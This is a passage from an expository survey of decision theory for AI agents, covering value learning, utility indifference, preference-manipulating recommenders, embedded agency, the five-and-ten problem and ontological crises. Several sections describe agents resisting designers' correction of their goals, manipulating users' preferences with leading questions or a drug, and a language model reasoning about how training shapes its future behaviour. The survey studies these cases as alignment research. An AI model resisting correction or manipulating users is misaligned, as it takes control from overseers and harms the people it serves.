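*Value learners and wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that can deliver a sandwich to a woman's home or workplace. Suppose the drone thinks she is equally likely to want it at either place, the right delivery is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and asking her reduces utility by 0.1. If it delivers without asking, its expected utility is 0.5. If it asks first and goes where she says, its expected utility is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, because it will know which utility function is correct by the time it delivers. If it instead evaluated that delivery using its present probabilities for the two utility functions, asking first would give only 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so it would never ask.

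The drone uses later values without breaking Omohundro's rule, because it has a single, unchanging utility function over histories (the expression in square brackets). Only its estimates change. *Value learners and wireheading* explains that the rule for revising them is abstract and determines in advance which actions and observations count as evidence. An agent that overwrote its utility function as it learned would be less stable. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent of that kind would modify itself to stop learning, since learning would replace the function it now uses to judge the future.

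A fixed rule can still be bad. Suppose deliveries to the home always succeed and deliveries to the workplace succeed 60% of the time. A neutral question gives the drone an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.7. If a leading question would always get the answer "home", and the rule accepts that answer as proof of what she wants, the expected utility is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. A better rule would ignore answers that the drone had arranged, because nobody can know in advance which way genuine evidence will move their own opinion.

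Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, traces this problem to a difference between learning values and learning facts. An agent learning values already has some, and these affect how willing it is to acquire new ones and whether it tries to manipulate the process. Armstrong finds that the problem can be fully solved for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, but adds that this assumption may be too restrictive.

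### Stable pointers to value

A drone that never asks leading questions may still have a reason to change what its customer really wants. Suppose an AI system correctly works out that it should satisfy a person's preferences, and that a drug would make her want nothing except more of the drug. Giving her the drug would make the system's task much easier. It could do this without misunderstanding its goal or tampering with its own code, because its utility function refers to her preferences, and those are part of the world it can change.

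Demski calls the missing piece a stable pointer to value. A pointer is an indirect reference, such as "whatever this person wants", which designers use because they cannot list everything the person wants. It is stable if it gives the system no incentive to interfere with what it refers to. A reward counter is an unstable pointer to chess victories, and the drug makes a person's future preferences an unstable pointer to her good.

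One possible remedy, like Dewey's, is for the system to predict the results of each plan and score them by the preferences she has now, which would rule out the drug. But she may not understand the plans of a system much more capable than she is, and her present preferences may include mistakes she would later correct. A related idea is to take feedback about a situation from outside it, so that the system would count her sober judgement of life on the drug but not her judgement while taking it. This helps if the system can tell which judgements to trust.

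*The Pointers Problem* raises the further difficulty that people value things in their own models of the world, and another agent's model may not contain those things. It calls the problem of pointing to values the main conceptual barrier to making AI systems do what people want. To protect or promote friendship, for example, a system would have to find something in its own model that corresponds to friendship, because a person who values friendship does not value any particular set of observations.

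### Compensating an agent for a change of goals

If designers discover that they gave a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. Armstrong's proposal for avoiding this, called utility indifference, is to compensate the agent for the change. Let v be its present utility function and w the one the designers may want to install. They give it a combined utility function U, whose value after the agent has done a is

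U = v if they make no change,

U = w + E(v given a and no change) − E(w given a and a change) if they make one.

The two expectations in the second line are the compensation. They are fixed by the time the change happens, so from then on the agent simply maximises w. Before the change, if p is the probability of a change given a, the expected value of U is

(1 − p) · E(v given a and no change) + p · [E(w given a and a change) + E(v given a and no change) − E(w given a and a change)].

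The two terms in w cancel, leaving E(v given a and no change). The probability p no longer appears, so the agent gains nothing by making the change more or less likely.

Suppose a robot expects to win eight games of chess if its designers leave it alone, but there is an even chance that they will change it to play checkers, at which it would win three. Preventing the change would take as long as winning one game of chess. If the robot cared only about chess, it would prevent the change, since seven wins are better than an even chance of eight or none. If it instead receives compensation of 8 − 3 = 5 when it is changed, the change is worth 3 + 5 = 8. Not interfering is then worth 8 whether or not the designers make the change, while preventing it is worth 7.

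The same cancellation makes the robot plan as if the switch could never happen, so it ignores losses at checkers that its designers care about. It would not practise checkers for an hour if doing so would raise its later wins from three to ten but mean one fewer win at chess. Nor would it spend any effort repairing a broken switch. It would even accept a bet that brought a small gain at chess if its designers made no change but ruined its prospects at checkers if they did, because compensation rises to match any fall in E(w).

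Utility indifference also departs from the standard theory because the same outcome can have different values. The value of three wins at checkers includes compensation that depends on what the robot could have expected from chess and on which act it chose. Like the disappointed gambler in Allais's example, the robot values a result partly by comparing it with results that did not happen. The designers can include those expectations in the description of the outcome, but the description then contains probabilities, which the theory was supposed to keep separate from utilities.

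### When a system can change its users' preferences

The drug is an extreme example, but systems already in use can affect what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by giving the user a changing cognitive state, θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, which scores the system's actions. The system's action at each step affects both the world and the user's θ at the next step. If no policy is best according to every θ the user could come to have, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous.

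In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob would hate to see them now and scores this at −100. Once he has seen them he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and scores each further one at 100. Doing nothing returns him to his original state of mind. One possible objective is to score each step by the preferences Bob has at the time:

R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₁(step 1) + R_θ₂(step 2) + …

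Over three steps, showing him conspiracies is then worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If doing nothing is worth 0, the system scores higher on this objective by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have an objective like this, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

Another objective uses θ₀, Bob's initial state, at every step. Showing him conspiracies is then worth −300, so the system doesn't show him any. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, it will keep showing him conspiracies to prevent him from recovering. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. It could happen when developers learn a person's preferences once and then train a system to satisfy them. A therapy chatbot built this way might encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that its user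 would otherwise have come to question.

These objectives resemble the hedonistic and realistic rules, except that the preferences belong to someone other than the agent. For a chess robot, scoring the future by present utility looks like the safe choice, because its designers chose the utility function and want it to last. For Bob, whether the result is good depends on whether his present preferences deserve to last, which can't be determined from the numbers alone. If the same numbers described a man who hated his first run and loved every run after it, many people would want the system to get him out of the house. Carroll and colleagues also note that including θ in the description of the state does not solve the problem. It specifies what Bob will want in each outcome, but not whether the system should judge the outcome by those preferences or by his present ones.

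Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including one of their own that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. Each objective either leads to influence that seems wrong or is so restrictive that the system should do nothing in many situations. Planning over a shorter period removes some of the system's incentives to influence people but can create others. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help friends whose preferences are changing, even without a general theory of how to do it.

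### Language models that reason about their training

Developers train language models by adjusting them in response to their outputs, so a model that understood this could try to influence what it becomes. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, published by the safety lab Apollo Research in October 2026, Højmark and Newman found that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons this way without prompting, even in tests that do not mention training. For example, it sometimes reasons that training could reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely later, and it takes this into account when deciding what to do. This kind of foresight distinguishes realistic agents from ignorant ones. The finding is much weaker evidence that GLM-5.3 has a stable utility function, because the reasoning appears only occasionally and the goals it seems to protect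 are ones it believes its developers want. It may therefore be trying to meet their expectations rather than preserve values of its own. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about how to obtain rewards during training. Better evidence of a stable utility function would be that the model protected the same goals in many different settings, including some where it expected training to reward it for giving them up.

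## When the agent's own choice is part of the world it evaluates

The chess robots that could replace their utility functions were still separate from their environment. A real robot makes its decisions in a computer that is part of its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems this raises for theories of rational choice. Some arise even when nobody disputes the value of any outcome.

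### Outside and inside the environment

Demski and Garrabrant contrast two imaginary agents. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from sequences of button presses to sequences of pictures. He can hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he never has to think about himself, because he is not part of the game.

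Emmy is inside the environment she is trying to improve, so her decision is one of the facts about it. She is smaller than the environment, so she cannot store a complete model of it. She is made of the same kinds of parts as the things around her, so they can damage or alter her, and some of them may work just as she does.

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised in 2000, is a mathematical model of an agent like Alexei. It considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and ignores those that do not fit what it has seen so far. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long has a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI takes the action a with the highest value of

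Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · (total reward from q after a, if AIXI's later choices are also the best available),

where the sum runs over the programs that still fit. Suppose there are only two, with lengths of 10 and 12 bits, and one move left to make. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer, so AIXI in effect considers it 80% probable. If pressing left earns 1 under the shorter program and nothing under the longer, it is worth 0.8. If pressing right earns nothing under the shorter program and 3 under the longer, it is worth 0.6, so AIXI presses left.

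AIXI considers only environments that a program could compute. No program can compute AIXI, so it never considers a world that contains AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic, because the theory treats agent and environment as different kinds of things. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI also assumes its own policy is fixed, so that nothing in the environment could overwrite it.

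### What maximising requires

An agent that maximises expected utility has to know what each act would lead to. The university applicant could compare applying with staying out because her table had a row for each. Savage's definition of an act includes such a row, and Alexei's game gives him a complete set. Emmy has no such set, because she will perform only one act, and a full description of her world includes that act and its results but not what her other options would have led to.

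She could try to infer the missing rows. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* describes an agent that knows some facts about the universe, including facts about itself, and picks the act that implies the set of facts it likes best. Jeffrey's agent, whose acts are propositions, does something similar with probabilities. Both methods can fail when the agent chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill.

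### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that cares only about money can take either bill. Obviously it should take the ten. But suppose it knows itself so well that it is already certain it will. The probability that it gets five dollars if it takes the five is then

P(takes the five and gets $5) / P(takes the five) = 0/0,

which is undefined, so the agent has nothing to compare the ten with. People can usually avoid this because, as Hájek pointed out, they may not know their choice until they have deliberated. A standard Bayesian agent has no such gap in its knowledge. It gives every logical truth a probability of 1, and the output of a known program is a matter of logic, so if it knows its own code it knows what it will do. Hájek's proposal to take conditional probabilities as basic would let the agent put a number in place of 0/0, but it would not determine which number.

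Demski and Garrabrant also give a version without probabilities. It consists of two programs, each of which can refer to the other's code:

- The universe returns 10 if the agent outputs 10, and 5 if the agent outputs 5.
- The agent spends some time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent outputs 5, the universe returns x, and if the agent outputs 10, the universe returns y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it outputs 5. Otherwise it outputs 10.

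One would expect the agent to find no such proof and take the ten. In fact, if it searches for long enough, it always takes the five. The reason is a theorem about provability that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove that a sentence P would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove P. With □P standing for "P is provable", the theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P.

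Let P be the sentence "if the agent outputs 5, the universe returns 5, and if the agent outputs 10, the universe returns 0". The argument has five steps:

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent eventually finds the proof and, since 5 is greater than 0, outputs 5.
2. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not output 10. In standard logic, an "if" sentence with a false condition is true whatever follows it, so the second half of P is true as well.
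4. P is therefore true if it is provable. The agent's proof system can reproduce this reasoning, so it can prove that P is true if provable.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent has made no logical mistake, since P is true, but P is true only because the agent never takes the ten. Thinking longer would not help, because the agent would find nothing that contradicts P.

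| | What the universe's program pays for it | What the agent proves about it |
|---|---|---|
| Take the five | 5 | 5 |
| Take the ten | 10 | 0 |

The agent chooses badly because it connects one of its acts to the wrong outcome, not because of its utilities. It values ten dollars more than five in every state, on every menu and at every time, and its list of possible payments is complete. The outcomes are therefore fixed in all three senses that expected utility theory might require.

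### More careful searches, uncertainty and experiments

The agent's program treats the two bills differently: it takes the five if it finds a certain proof, and otherwise takes the ten. A fairer design searches for any proof of what both acts lead to, starting with the shortest, and takes the act that the proof shows to be better. This agent takes the ten, because there is a very short proof of the true payments. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the universe becomes harder to analyse. If we replace the universe with a more complicated program that pays the same amounts, the agent finds a spurious proof before the true one and may again take the five.

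Another suggestion is that no agent can be certain of its own acts, because its hardware might fail. This removes the 0/0, but the resulting estimate can be equally unhelpful. Suppose a robot is almost sure to take the left-hand path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. A damaged robot would probably come to harm, so the robot judges that going right is dangerous and goes left. The right-hand path may be better, but the robot has only estimated how a damaged robot would fare there.

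A robot could also learn about its options by occasionally trying one at random. This often works, provided the robot cannot predict when it will experiment. But an unpredictable act can have different results from the same act done as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a robot applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer may overlook a small random chance of theft, so a theft committed as an experiment could be very profitable, but a robot with a policy of stealing would not get the job.

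People manage to take the ten without any of these devices. Someone who knows she will take it might say that she would have to be blind to take the five, but this strange prediction doesn't lead her to choose badly. Demski and Garrabrant use the problem to show that nobody can yet state exactly what people are doing when they get it right, not because they worry that intelligent machines will get stuck on such choices. The problem looks easy from outside because whoever sets it describes a world with a gap for the agent, and can then try different agents in that gap. Describing the world this way already treats it as a function of the agent's choice.

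### Copies, predictors and the road that disproves its map

Even an agent that knows how its world works may be unsure how much of that world its decision controls. Suppose the twins in Broome's game are robots with the same code and experiences, and Emmy is one of them. If she treats the other robot's act as a fact outside her control, being nasty gets her more whatever that robot does. If she treats her decision as controlling both robots, being nice gets her 5 and being nasty gets her 1, so she should be nice. The two views share the same payoffs but use different functions from her acts to outcomes. If the other robot is only similar to her, she presumably has less control over it, but there is no agreed way to measure how much less.

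Other agents can also predict Emmy and tell her what they predict. If she always does the opposite of what she hears, nobody can tell her an accurate prediction. If she would fulfil some predictions after hearing them, a predictor can steer her by choosing which of those to tell her. She can gain by deciding beforehand how to respond to each prediction.

Her beliefs can affect the world in a similar way. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone making a map of a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. If the map shows the road going east, they will build it going west, and vice versa, so no definite map can be accurate. The case resembles the liar paradox, the sentence "This sentence is not true". Expected utility theory usually assumes that the world an agent assigns probabilities to does not depend on those probabilities, but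 here it does.

Something similar happens in rock-paper-scissors when both players can predict each other better than chance, because each would change her move in response to the other's prediction. Game theorists avoid the paradox by having both players choose each move with probability one-third, so that neither can gain by changing. But this only specifies what the players should believe about each other, not how they could have learned it. If each tried to find out by simulating the other, the simulations would never end.

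### Intervening on the act or on the program

Under causal decision theory, the agent imagines that something outside it sets its action, while everything the action does not cause stays the same. In the five-and-ten problem, we disconnect the agent's program from its output, set the output to 10 and run the universe, which returns 10. This method does not use the agent's reasons for acting, so it avoids both the 0/0 and the spurious proof.

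Someone still has to decide where to make the cut. If Emmy cuts at her own body, her copy's act stays the same whatever she does, so she is nasty to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory moves the cut. According to *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, an agent should choose as though it controlled the logical output of the abstract computation it carries out. Emmy and her copy both carry out that computation, so Emmy would be nice. But a program has only one possible output for a given input, so to consider a different one, she has to suppose something logically impossible and decide which other logical facts would change with it. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, regard this as the theory's weak point, because nobody has defined such suppositions mathematically. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* also leaves open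 how to represent the non-causal effects of changing an agent's decision function.

Some philosophers deny that cases involving predictors require this repair. Suppose a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a transparent box if and only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. A second box holds a thousand dollars. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that the rational choice is to take both, which yields a thousand dollars more than taking only the first, whatever the first contains. Schwarz accepts that people who take one box, though irrational in his view, almost always leave as millionaires, while most of the others leave with a thousand dollars. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who later developed functional decision theory from the same idea, instead judge a way of choosing by how well the people who use it do. Both sides value the money equally but disagree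 about which comparison between acts is relevant.

### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

The problem of the map has a more complete solution. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program will ever stop. Ordinary oracles form a hierarchy, because none can answer every question about programs that use it. In 2015, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano showed that there are oracles, called reflective oracles, that answer questions about the probable output of programs that consult the same oracle. Reflective oracles avoid paradox by answering some questions at random.

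Suppose the road builders ask a reflective oracle whether the road is more likely to go east than west. They build west if the answer is yes and east if it is no. The oracle answers yes half of the time, so the road is equally likely to go east or west. This is the borderline case where the oracle may give either answer.

Reflective oracles also help agents learn about one another. Meulemans and colleagues explain why an agent cannot simply add another agent's strategy to its list of hypotheses. Doing so changes the first agent's beliefs and may change its strategy, which the second agent then has to add to its own list, and so on. A list is adequate only if it already includes the strategies that agents using it would adopt. Researchers have used reflective oracles to construct such a list for a version of AIXI. But these agents need unlimited computing power, and Demski and Garrabrant object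 that such agents must know every consequence of their own beliefs. The agents also treat themselves as separate from the environments they consider, so Emmy could use the oracle to predict a world that reacts to her without learning which parts of it to count as her own choice.

### Scoring the execution histories of programs

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, considers the problem from the point of view of a decision program. The program has access to its own code S and an input X, which contains all its memories and observations, and must return an output Y. The universe is a larger program that runs S inside it. If S returns Y on input X, every program that runs S on X receives Y. The choice of Y can also affect programs that never run S but contain something logically equivalent, such as a copy written in different code.

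The outcomes in this theory are execution histories, which are complete records of how programs run. An agent that is unsure which program is its universe, or that cares about several, has a utility function over lists of histories, with one history for each program. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of returning Y on input X as

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E),

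where the sum runs over the possible lists of histories E. M, which Dai calls a mathematical intuition, is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the agent returned Y.

Dai illustrates the theory with a problem called counterfactual mugging. An agent has $100, and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the agent is asked to hand over the $100. If it lands tails, a predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the predictor expects that the agent would have paid on heads. If the predictor is always right and utility equals money, an agent that pays on heads ends up with nothing in the heads history and $10,100 in the tails history, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses has $100 in both. Dai's agent therefore pays even after seeing heads, because it still cares about the history in which the coin landed tails.

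The theory also allows valuations other than this average. Because U takes the whole list as its input, what happens in one history can matter more or less depending on what happens in another. Savage's formula rules this out, since it values the outcome in each state separately and adds up the results.

The five-and-ten problem reappears in M. The agent chooses well if M assigns probability 1 to the history in which it takes the ten and receives 10, but it takes the five if M accepts the spurious proof. Dai leaves M as a placeholder and says that nobody knows how to handle uncertainty about mathematics. Nobody knows how to translate a person's preferences about the physical world into preferences about how programs run, either.

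Dai later changed the theory so that the agent chooses a complete mapping from inputs to outputs and then follows it. A card game from Demski and Garrabrant shows why the change can matter. Alice draws a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob does best by being accurate, and he reasons well about how Alice plays.

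| Alice's rule | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always show | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Show only a low card | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Show only a high card | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Never show | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |

If Alice has a low card, she can avoid any loss by showing it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so her best rule is never to show her card. To choose such a rule, an agent has to foresee every input it might receive. The number of possible rules also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Ten possible inputs and two possible outputs give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that an embedded agent can choose this way, because it has to be able to think of new possibilities later.

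### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans and colleagues avoid logically impossible suppositions by making the agent uncertain about itself. AIXI's hypotheses are environments, while their agent's hypotheses are universes, each of which generates the agent's actions along with everything it observes. When the agent acts, it learns something about which universe it is in. After a history h and an act a, it expects an observation e with probability

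ρ(e given h and a) = Σ w(λ given h and a) · λ(e given h and a),

where the sum runs over universes λ, and w is the agent's probability for each. An embedded best response is a policy that maximises expected reward according to these predictions. The agent treats its choice as evidence, as Jeffrey's agent does.

Their main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two agents that are identical but do not know it. In each round, both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The agents care only about the current round. Each starts with some probability α that the other is a copy of itself, and otherwise thinks that the other's strategy is unrelated to its own. If b is its current probability that they are copies and c is the chance that an unrelated player cooperates, the two acts are worth

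cooperate: 2b + (1 − b) · 2c

defect: b + (1 − b) · (1 + 2c).

The difference is 2b − 1, so the agent cooperates once it is more than 50% sure that it is facing a copy.

Suppose α is 0.1, and the chance that an unrelated strategy would have defected in every round so far is 1/2 after one round, 1/4 after two, 1/8 after three and 1/16 after four. Both agents defect at first, and each matching defection raises the probability that they are copies, to 0.18, 0.31, 0.47 and then 0.64, so they cooperate from the fifth round on. Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents should often start with a fairly high α, because a universe with two copies of one program takes less code to describe than one with two different programs. AIXI's rule for weighting programs would therefore favour the universe with two copies.

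To avoid dividing by zero, the theory requires the agent to give every possible history some probability, however small. The agent can do this by including a single hypothesis on which everything happens at random. In the limit, an agent may still become certain of its act. Meulemans and colleagues work out what the other act would lead to by considering a series of beliefs that approach certainty. Suppose the chance that both players cooperate is 1 − ε, the chance that both defect is ε, and ε shrinks towards zero. At every stage, the other player is certain to defect if the agent does, so the agent keeps that belief in the limit and cooperates.

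If a different series assigned the remaining chance ε to the case in which only the agent defects, defecting would be worth 3 and the agent should defect. This freedom to choose the series also allows a bad choice in the five-and-ten problem. An agent can be certain of taking the five while the series assigns its vanishing chance of taking the ten to the case in which it receives nothing. It then takes the five and never observes anything that contradicts its beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that in any environment, for any policies that do not involve chance, there are beliefs that make those policies best responses and that experience never contradicts. For example, the agent may believe that any departure from its habits would be a disaster. Experimenting more can correct such beliefs, but it can also lead the agent to do something that disables it.

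Causal decision theorists would also object to the cooperation itself, as Broome did in the case of the twins. Meulemans and colleagues reply that treating a choice as an intervention from outside is artificial when the agent's deliberation is part of the universe. They admit that an agent of the older kind can reach the same cooperation if it wrongly believes that its own move causes the other player's. The players' behavior therefore doesn't show whether they see themselves as part of the world.

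The agent's predictions become accurate only if the true universe, including the agent, is among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter examined a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions and observations together, and found that its behaviour falls outside its own hypotheses, so it fails to learn from some sequences of events. Meulemans and colleagues solve this with reflective oracles, or with a related device of their own. Both require all the agents to share the same oracle, and no computer could run such an agent exactly. A practical version would have to approximate, and its hypotheses would then probably not include the universe it was in.

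## When the agent's concepts change

If all of an agent's hypotheses about the universe are false, it may eventually need new ones, and these may describe the world in terms that the old ones lacked. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and tries to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum theory, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of objects and properties that an agent uses to describe the world.

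The crisis arises because a utility function gives numbers only to the items on a particular list. Suppose O₀ is the set of situations that the old ontology can describe, and O₁ the set for the new one. The agent has a function from O₀ to numbers but needs one from O₁. Its old function gives the new situations no values, rather than low or uncertain ones, so the agent has nothing to average when it compares plans. Even if it knew exactly which quantum state each plan would produce, it could not rank the plans.

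An agent could avoid the crisis by valuing only its own observations, as AIXI does, because a new theory doesn't change them. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about what happens in the world, and such an agent might resort to wireheading.

### From four squares to five

De Blanc's method translates utilities between models with finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the agent observes something. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state. The two models can have different states but must have the same actions and observations.

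The method looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state s is then an average over the old states t:

U′(s) = Σ φ(t given s) · U(t).

To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a map ψ in the other direction. With a good pair of maps, either model can replace the other. The agent can translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The same should work in reverse, and the translated states should produce the right observations. De Blanc therefore chooses φ and ψ to minimise

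Σ D(T₁ˣ, ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁, A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ˣ, φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀, A₁ψ).

The sums run over actions, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. If the models differ only in the names of their states, a perfect pair of maps matches the names.

In de Blanc's example, a robot believes that it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a search program from random starting points and found several local optima, which are pairs of maps that no small change would improve. The best result from ten runs gave this φ:

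| New square | Old square |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one-half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The fifth square gets a utility of 1 and the others get 0, so the robot should still go to the right end. De Blanc finds this the most plausible answer. One could also argue for the fourth square, which is as far from the left end as the robot originally wanted to be.

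The middle square shows where the method gives no clear answer. Suppose the robot's goal had been the second of the original four squares. The method would now give the second square a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. But if the designers chose the old square because it was one step from the left end, the middle square should have a utility of 0. If they chose it because it was two steps from the right end, the middle square should have a utility of 1 and the second square 0. The models don't include the designers' reasons. They also fit each other worst at the middle square. If we translate it into the old model and back, it returns to itself only 28% of the time, while either end always does.

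The method does not use the utility function until φ is complete, so two robots with the same models and opposite goals would use the same translation. The translation preserves what the old states were useful for predicting, which may differ from what made them valuable. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies, and offers it as a starting point for work on the subject.

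### Becoming aware of new possibilities

People rarely replace a whole ontology at once. More often they think of something they had overlooked, which economists and philosophers call growing awareness. *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (Steele and Stefánsson 2021) describes someone deciding whether to go to the cinema. She knows that tonight's film will be in French or German and thinks it will be a thriller or a comedy. If she realises that it could be a drama, her set of possibilities expands. She could also refine the set by realising that the language could be easy or difficult, which splits the possibilities she already had.

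Bayes's rule covers neither case. Karni and Vierø (2010) propose a rule for both in *Reverse Bayesianism*. One of their examples is Columbus, who presumably considered losing ships, turning back and reaching India, but could not have considered discovering a new continent.

In their theory, a state specifies which outcome each act would have. Two acts and two outcomes give 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third outcome raises the number to 3² = 9. Discovering a third act instead raises it to 2³ = 8, because each old state splits in two. The rule requires any two old states s and t to keep their relative probabilities:

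P′(s) / P′(t) = P(s) / P(t).

If a state has split, the rule applies to the total probability of its parts. Suppose the cinema-goer gives a thriller a probability of 0.6 and a comedy 0.4, then thinks of dramas and gives them 0.25. The probabilities of a thriller and a comedy fall to 0.45 and 0.30, still in the ratio of three to two. The rule does not determine the 0.25. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory does not determine a person's starting probabilities either.

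Utilities change even less in this theory. Karni and Vierø assume that a discovery does not affect how someone ranks lotteries over the old outcomes, so her new utility function agrees with the old one on those lotteries. She still has to decide how much she values the new outcome. Karni and Vierø (2016) extend the theory to people who expect to discover things they cannot yet imagine, and who assign a utility in advance to outcomes that they cannot describe and that may not exist.

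Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule for probabilities fails when a new possibility is evidence about the old ones. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house after she told him she would be working late. He is convinced they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, a possibility that had not occurred to him. He now reasonably considers an affair less probable, relative to the possibility that they are simply good friends.

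Refinement can have the same effect. Suppose the cinema-goer first considers a thriller and a comedy equally probable. When she thinks about how difficult the film's language might be, she remembers that the cinema's owner has simple tastes and becomes 80% confident that the language will be easy. If she expects 70% of films in easy language and 30% of films in difficult language to be thrillers, her probability of a thriller rises to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

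One could object that she already knew the owner's tastes and has only corrected a careless estimate. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she could not have drawn the inference before, because she lacked the idea that connects the owner to the genre. One could also divide the change into two steps, so that she first becomes aware of the new possibility, as the rule requires, and then learns something from it. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step artificial, because nothing happens to her to prompt it. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) instead divides the process into revising what the person is aware of and extending her beliefs to cover it, and argues that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second.

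Karni and Vierø's rule remains plausible when the new possibilities have no bearing on the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that any general rule could identify which beliefs should stay fixed, because a new distinction can change how a person understands every proposition she already had.

### What happens when an outcome splits

The theories so far mostly revise probabilities. Dietrich (2016), in *Savage's theorem under changing awareness*, allows utilities to change too. In each context, a person groups the detailed possibilities into coarser outcomes and states, and may leave some possibilities out. Her situation resembles that of someone moving between Savage's small worlds. Dietrich extends Savage's postulates across contexts, so that, for example, she must rank two acts the same way in every context in which she can conceive of both. He proves that her preferences satisfy six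 such axioms exactly when she maximises expected utility in each context and follows three rules:

- The utilities of outcomes that appear in both contexts change only by a choice of zero and unit.
- The probabilities of events that appear in both contexts all change in the same proportion.
- Some probabilities, such as those of coin tosses, stay the same however she describes the events.

If the context never changes, Dietrich's theorem is Savage's theorem. Unlike Karni and Vierø, Dietrich lets the probability of an event change when a person divides it into parts. For example, someone may think that war between two countries is likely, then notice that one would have to attack the other, and consider each attack improbable.

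The rules do not determine the value of an outcome's parts. Suppose the cinema-goer considers a French film and a German film equally probable. A French film has a utility of 6, a German film 2 and an evening at home 3. Going out is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, so she goes. Then it occurs to her that half of French films may be too difficult for her to follow. She now replaces "a French film" with two outcomes, a French film she can follow and one she can't, and needs a utility for each in place of the 6. Here are three ways to choose them.

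| | Easy French film | Difficult French film | Value of going out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the old utility | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Preserve the old average | 16 | −4 | 4 |
| Value each film afresh | 6 | −4 | 1.5 |

A map like de Blanc's that sent both kinds of film to "a French film" would give each kind the old utility. If she had been valuing both kinds all along, Jeffrey's averaging rule would require the old utility to be an average of theirs, but she had never thought of them. If she values each kind afresh, she stays at home, although nobody has told her anything about tonight's film and she may want exactly what she always wanted from an evening out. All three rows satisfy Dietrich's rules. Only a German film and an evening at home are outcomes both before and after the split, and the rules require only that she still prefer the evening at home to the German film.

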